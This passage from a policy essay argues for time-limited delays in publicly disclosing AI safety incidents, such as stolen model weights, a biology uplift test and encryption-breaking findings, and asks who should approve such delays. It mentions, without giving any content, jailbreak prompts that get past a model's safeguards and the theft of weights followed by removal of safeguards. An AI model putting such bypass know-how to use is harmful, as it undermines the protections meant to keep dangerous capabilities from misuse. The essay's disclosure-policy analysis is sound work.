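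Careful developers may benefit as well. If AI developers had to publish serious incidents and delays were rare, customers could take a developer's silence as good news, as the SEC expected investors to do under Item 1.05. At present, a silent developer may have had no serious incidents, reported one confidentially to a state office, or had one that no law covers.

### When the danger has no end date

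Critics could object that many AI hazards can't be patched the way a manufacturer fixes a pump controller. A recipe for a biological weapon, for example, would stay dangerous for decades because nobody can remove people's vulnerability to it. If the Attorney General had to renew the delay every 30 or 60 days, the renewals would become a formality, or an official would eventually forget one and the recipe would be disclosed.

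This objection holds for recipes, but few disclosures consist only of a recipe. The developer can publish the more general parts of a finding at once, and some of the details become safe to publish when it improves its safeguards. Redaction suits the details that remain. As under the SEC's rule, someone outside the company could approve the redaction and review it again on a set date. Missing that date should lead to a penalty for the developer, not automatic publication.

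### Would a duty to publish discourage testing?

If a new duty required developers to publish any dangerous capability they find, some may look less hard for them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Requiring disclosure would not be worthwhile if it led developers to make fewer such findings, even if the public learned of more of them.

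The law could reduce this risk by tying the duty to publish to events that can occur whether or not a developer looks for problems, such as the release of a model, a theft or a loss of control. It could also require certain tests before release, as some AI rules already do in general terms. A developer could still run those tests half-heartedly, even without a duty to publish, but the duty might make that problem worse.

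### Secret use during a delay

While a finding stays secret, the people who know about it can use it. An intelligence agency could use an undisclosed attack to read messages. A developer could exploit a capability in its own business without its competitors or customers knowing that the capability exists. Outsiders cannot audit any of this. VandeHei could not establish whether all the developers had paused their encryption work when the government asked them to, although he had sources close to the matter.

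An auditor with access could check part of it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. An auditor could use these methods to confirm that a developer was hiding a real danger, but not to find out what anyone had done with it, so the law would also have to require a log of who had access to the finding and when.

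A log kept by a developer would offer some protection against the developer but none against an intelligence agency. The best reply to the objection is probably that permanent secrecy is worse. A fixed disclosure date means that defenders will eventually learn of the finding, ending the agency's advantage. An agency that wants to keep that advantage will try to extend the date, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone.

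### Stolen model weights

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of Penhallow's most capable model. It can then run the model on its own computers and remove the safeguards, and Penhallow cannot get the copy back.

All this makes the theft very serious, but that seriousness is not a reason for delay under the Justice Department's test, because the thief has the model whether or not Penhallow announces it. Penhallow could normally publish at once that someone had copied the weights, which model they belonged to and what sort of misuse to expect. Other developers that use the same cloud provider could then check their own systems. Penhallow should withhold how the thief got in until it and the provider have closed that route.

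Penhallow might have to delay the whole notice if the thief does not know that it has discovered the theft. The intruder may still be inside the network, or the police may be about to seize a server that holds the only stolen copy of the weights. A successful seizure would undo the theft, which gives AI an unusually strong case for delay. The delay should end once the police have acted, Penhallow has removed the intruder, or the weights have appeared online, because there would then be little left to protect. A delay of thirty days would often be enough.

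If Penhallow were a listed company and the theft were material, Item 1.05 would also apply. The two delays would need the same dates, since publishing either notice would reveal the theft.

The SEC's rule fits this case best because it is a cyberattack and the Justice Department already has categories for most of the dangers.

### A test result on biological weapons

Suppose Penhallow asks 20 biology students to plan how to produce a dangerous virus with the help of its new model. Twelve come up with a workable plan, compared with three in a second group of 20 who have only a search engine.

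Penhallow could publish those numbers straight away, along with a statement that the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold and a description of the planned safeguards. Legislators, customers and other developers would learn what they most need to know. The company should not publish the name of the virus, the steps where the model helped most, the students' plans, or any prompt that gets past the safeguards.

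Publishing even the numbers carries some risk, because a would-be attacker could learn from them that the model is worth trying. The risk is slight if Penhallow has not released the model, and moderate if it sells access with good safeguards. It is greater if Penhallow has already published the weights for anyone to download, because nobody can then withdraw the model. In that case, a short delay might be justified while hosting sites take the model down, but not a long one, since other people can run similar tests and find the same thing.

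Each of the withheld details has a different ending:

- **The prompt** becomes safe to publish when Penhallow has changed its safeguards and checked that the prompt, and obvious variations on it, no longer work.
- **The name of the virus** might become safe when companies that make DNA to order can recognize and refuse requests for its genes. That could take months, and a few suppliers may never screen their orders.
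- **The steps and the plans** may never become safe. A redaction with outside approval and a yearly review would suit them better than a delay.

Most of an AI safety finding should be disclosed immediately, and the most dangerous details should never be disclosed. A delay would be useful for a prompt and perhaps a name.

### Who should decide?

The three cases require knowledge of police work, biology and mathematics. No single agency has expertise in all three, and the agencies that know most about a danger often have their own reasons for secrecy.

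| Possible decision maker | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Attorney General, through the FBI | Already decides SEC requests within days and consults other agencies | Less expertise in biology and AI; an interest in protecting investigations |
| The NSA | Great expertise in cryptography; already examines unreleased models | Gathers intelligence, so it can gain from weaknesses that stay secret |
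| CAISI | Already hears of findings from developers; not an intelligence agency | Fewer staff and less technical skill than the NSA, on VandeHei's account |
| A state office that receives incident reports | Already has a legal role | Probably little access to classified information; states may disagree |
| A panel of outside experts | Expertise without a government agency's interests | No legal power; each panel covers one field |
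| An auditor that the developer hires | Knows the developer's systems | Depends on the developer for its fees |

VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime," and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Having an agency with this much influence over developers judge delay requests would be convenient but worrying.

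Cryptographers remember the government's past interest in their field. In the 1970s the Patent Office invoked a 1951 secrecy law against a researcher named Davida and ordered him to disclose the principles of his invention only to federal agents, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Much later, Edward Snowden's disclosures exposed a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Kostyuk and Landau write that this revealed a weakness in NIST's process at best, and bad intent by the government at worst. NIST still remained a largely trusted source of international standards.

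The NSA's recent conduct is more reassuring. VandeHei says it published its warning sooner than the developers had expected, and Soghoian, who is no admirer of the agency, calls it the most useful source of technical information that week. But the warning came months after the first private talks. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time the government spent preparing a defense. Soghoian also asks, without evidence, whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use.

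The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a possible model for an outside panel. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break. Most are at universities in the United States and Europe, and some also have ties to companies. The group can judge whether an attack is practical much better than the Justice Department can. But a panel that sees secret findings has to keep them secret, which limits how far it can reassure anyone else.

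A sensible arrangement would have the Attorney General, or an equivalent official, make the first decision, when speed matters most, with technical advice from the NSA, CAISI or a panel, depending on the hazard. Any extension would need the agreement of someone outside the intelligence agencies and the police. Under the SEC's rule, a second decision maker comes in only after 120 days. For AI, that should happen earlier, perhaps after 30 days, and the second decision maker should have staff who can follow the technical argument.

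### Notices, counts and conditions

Nobody appears to have drafted rules for such a delay. The choices below are inferred from the SEC's experience and the events of December 2026.

A public notice that a delay exists would stop people from assuming that no disclosure means no problem, but it could also start rumors. Otto reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) that the cryptographers' group launched amid speculation about AI and encryption, before any public evidence of a practical break, and Knodel observes that the launch itself fed the speculation. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, readers would quickly guess which one had the delay, and an intruder might too.

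The official should therefore decide about the notice case by case. For the encryption weaknesses, an early notice with practical advice would have done more good than harm, at least once the largest companies had begun to prepare. For stolen weights and an intruder still inside the network, there should be no notice until the delay ends.

A yearly count is easier to defend. It should give the number of requests, approvals, refusals and extensions, and the total length of the delays that ended that year. The SEC's rule does not provide for such a count, so the number of delays under it remains unknown. If a year had only one or two AI delays, the figures could be published a year late to avoid identifying a developer whose delay was still in force.

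When a delay ends, the developer should have to publish the dates of the delay and the reason for it, unless publishing the reason would still be dangerous. AT&T and F5 gave the dates of the Justice Department's determinations but not the grounds for them. Readers of an AI incident report would want to know whether the developer was waiting for a patch or an arrest, and whether that patch or arrest ever happened.

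The official's decision should name that event at the start. The delay should end when the event occurs or on the expiry date, whichever comes first, unless an official extends it. The developer should also have to tell the government about the incident on time, whether or not the public notice is delayed.

The most important condition may be that if Penhallow gets a delay because its model has a dangerous capability, it cannot release that model or sell it to new customers while the danger is undisclosed. Otherwise the delay would give Penhallow a commercial advantage and little reason to hurry with the fix.
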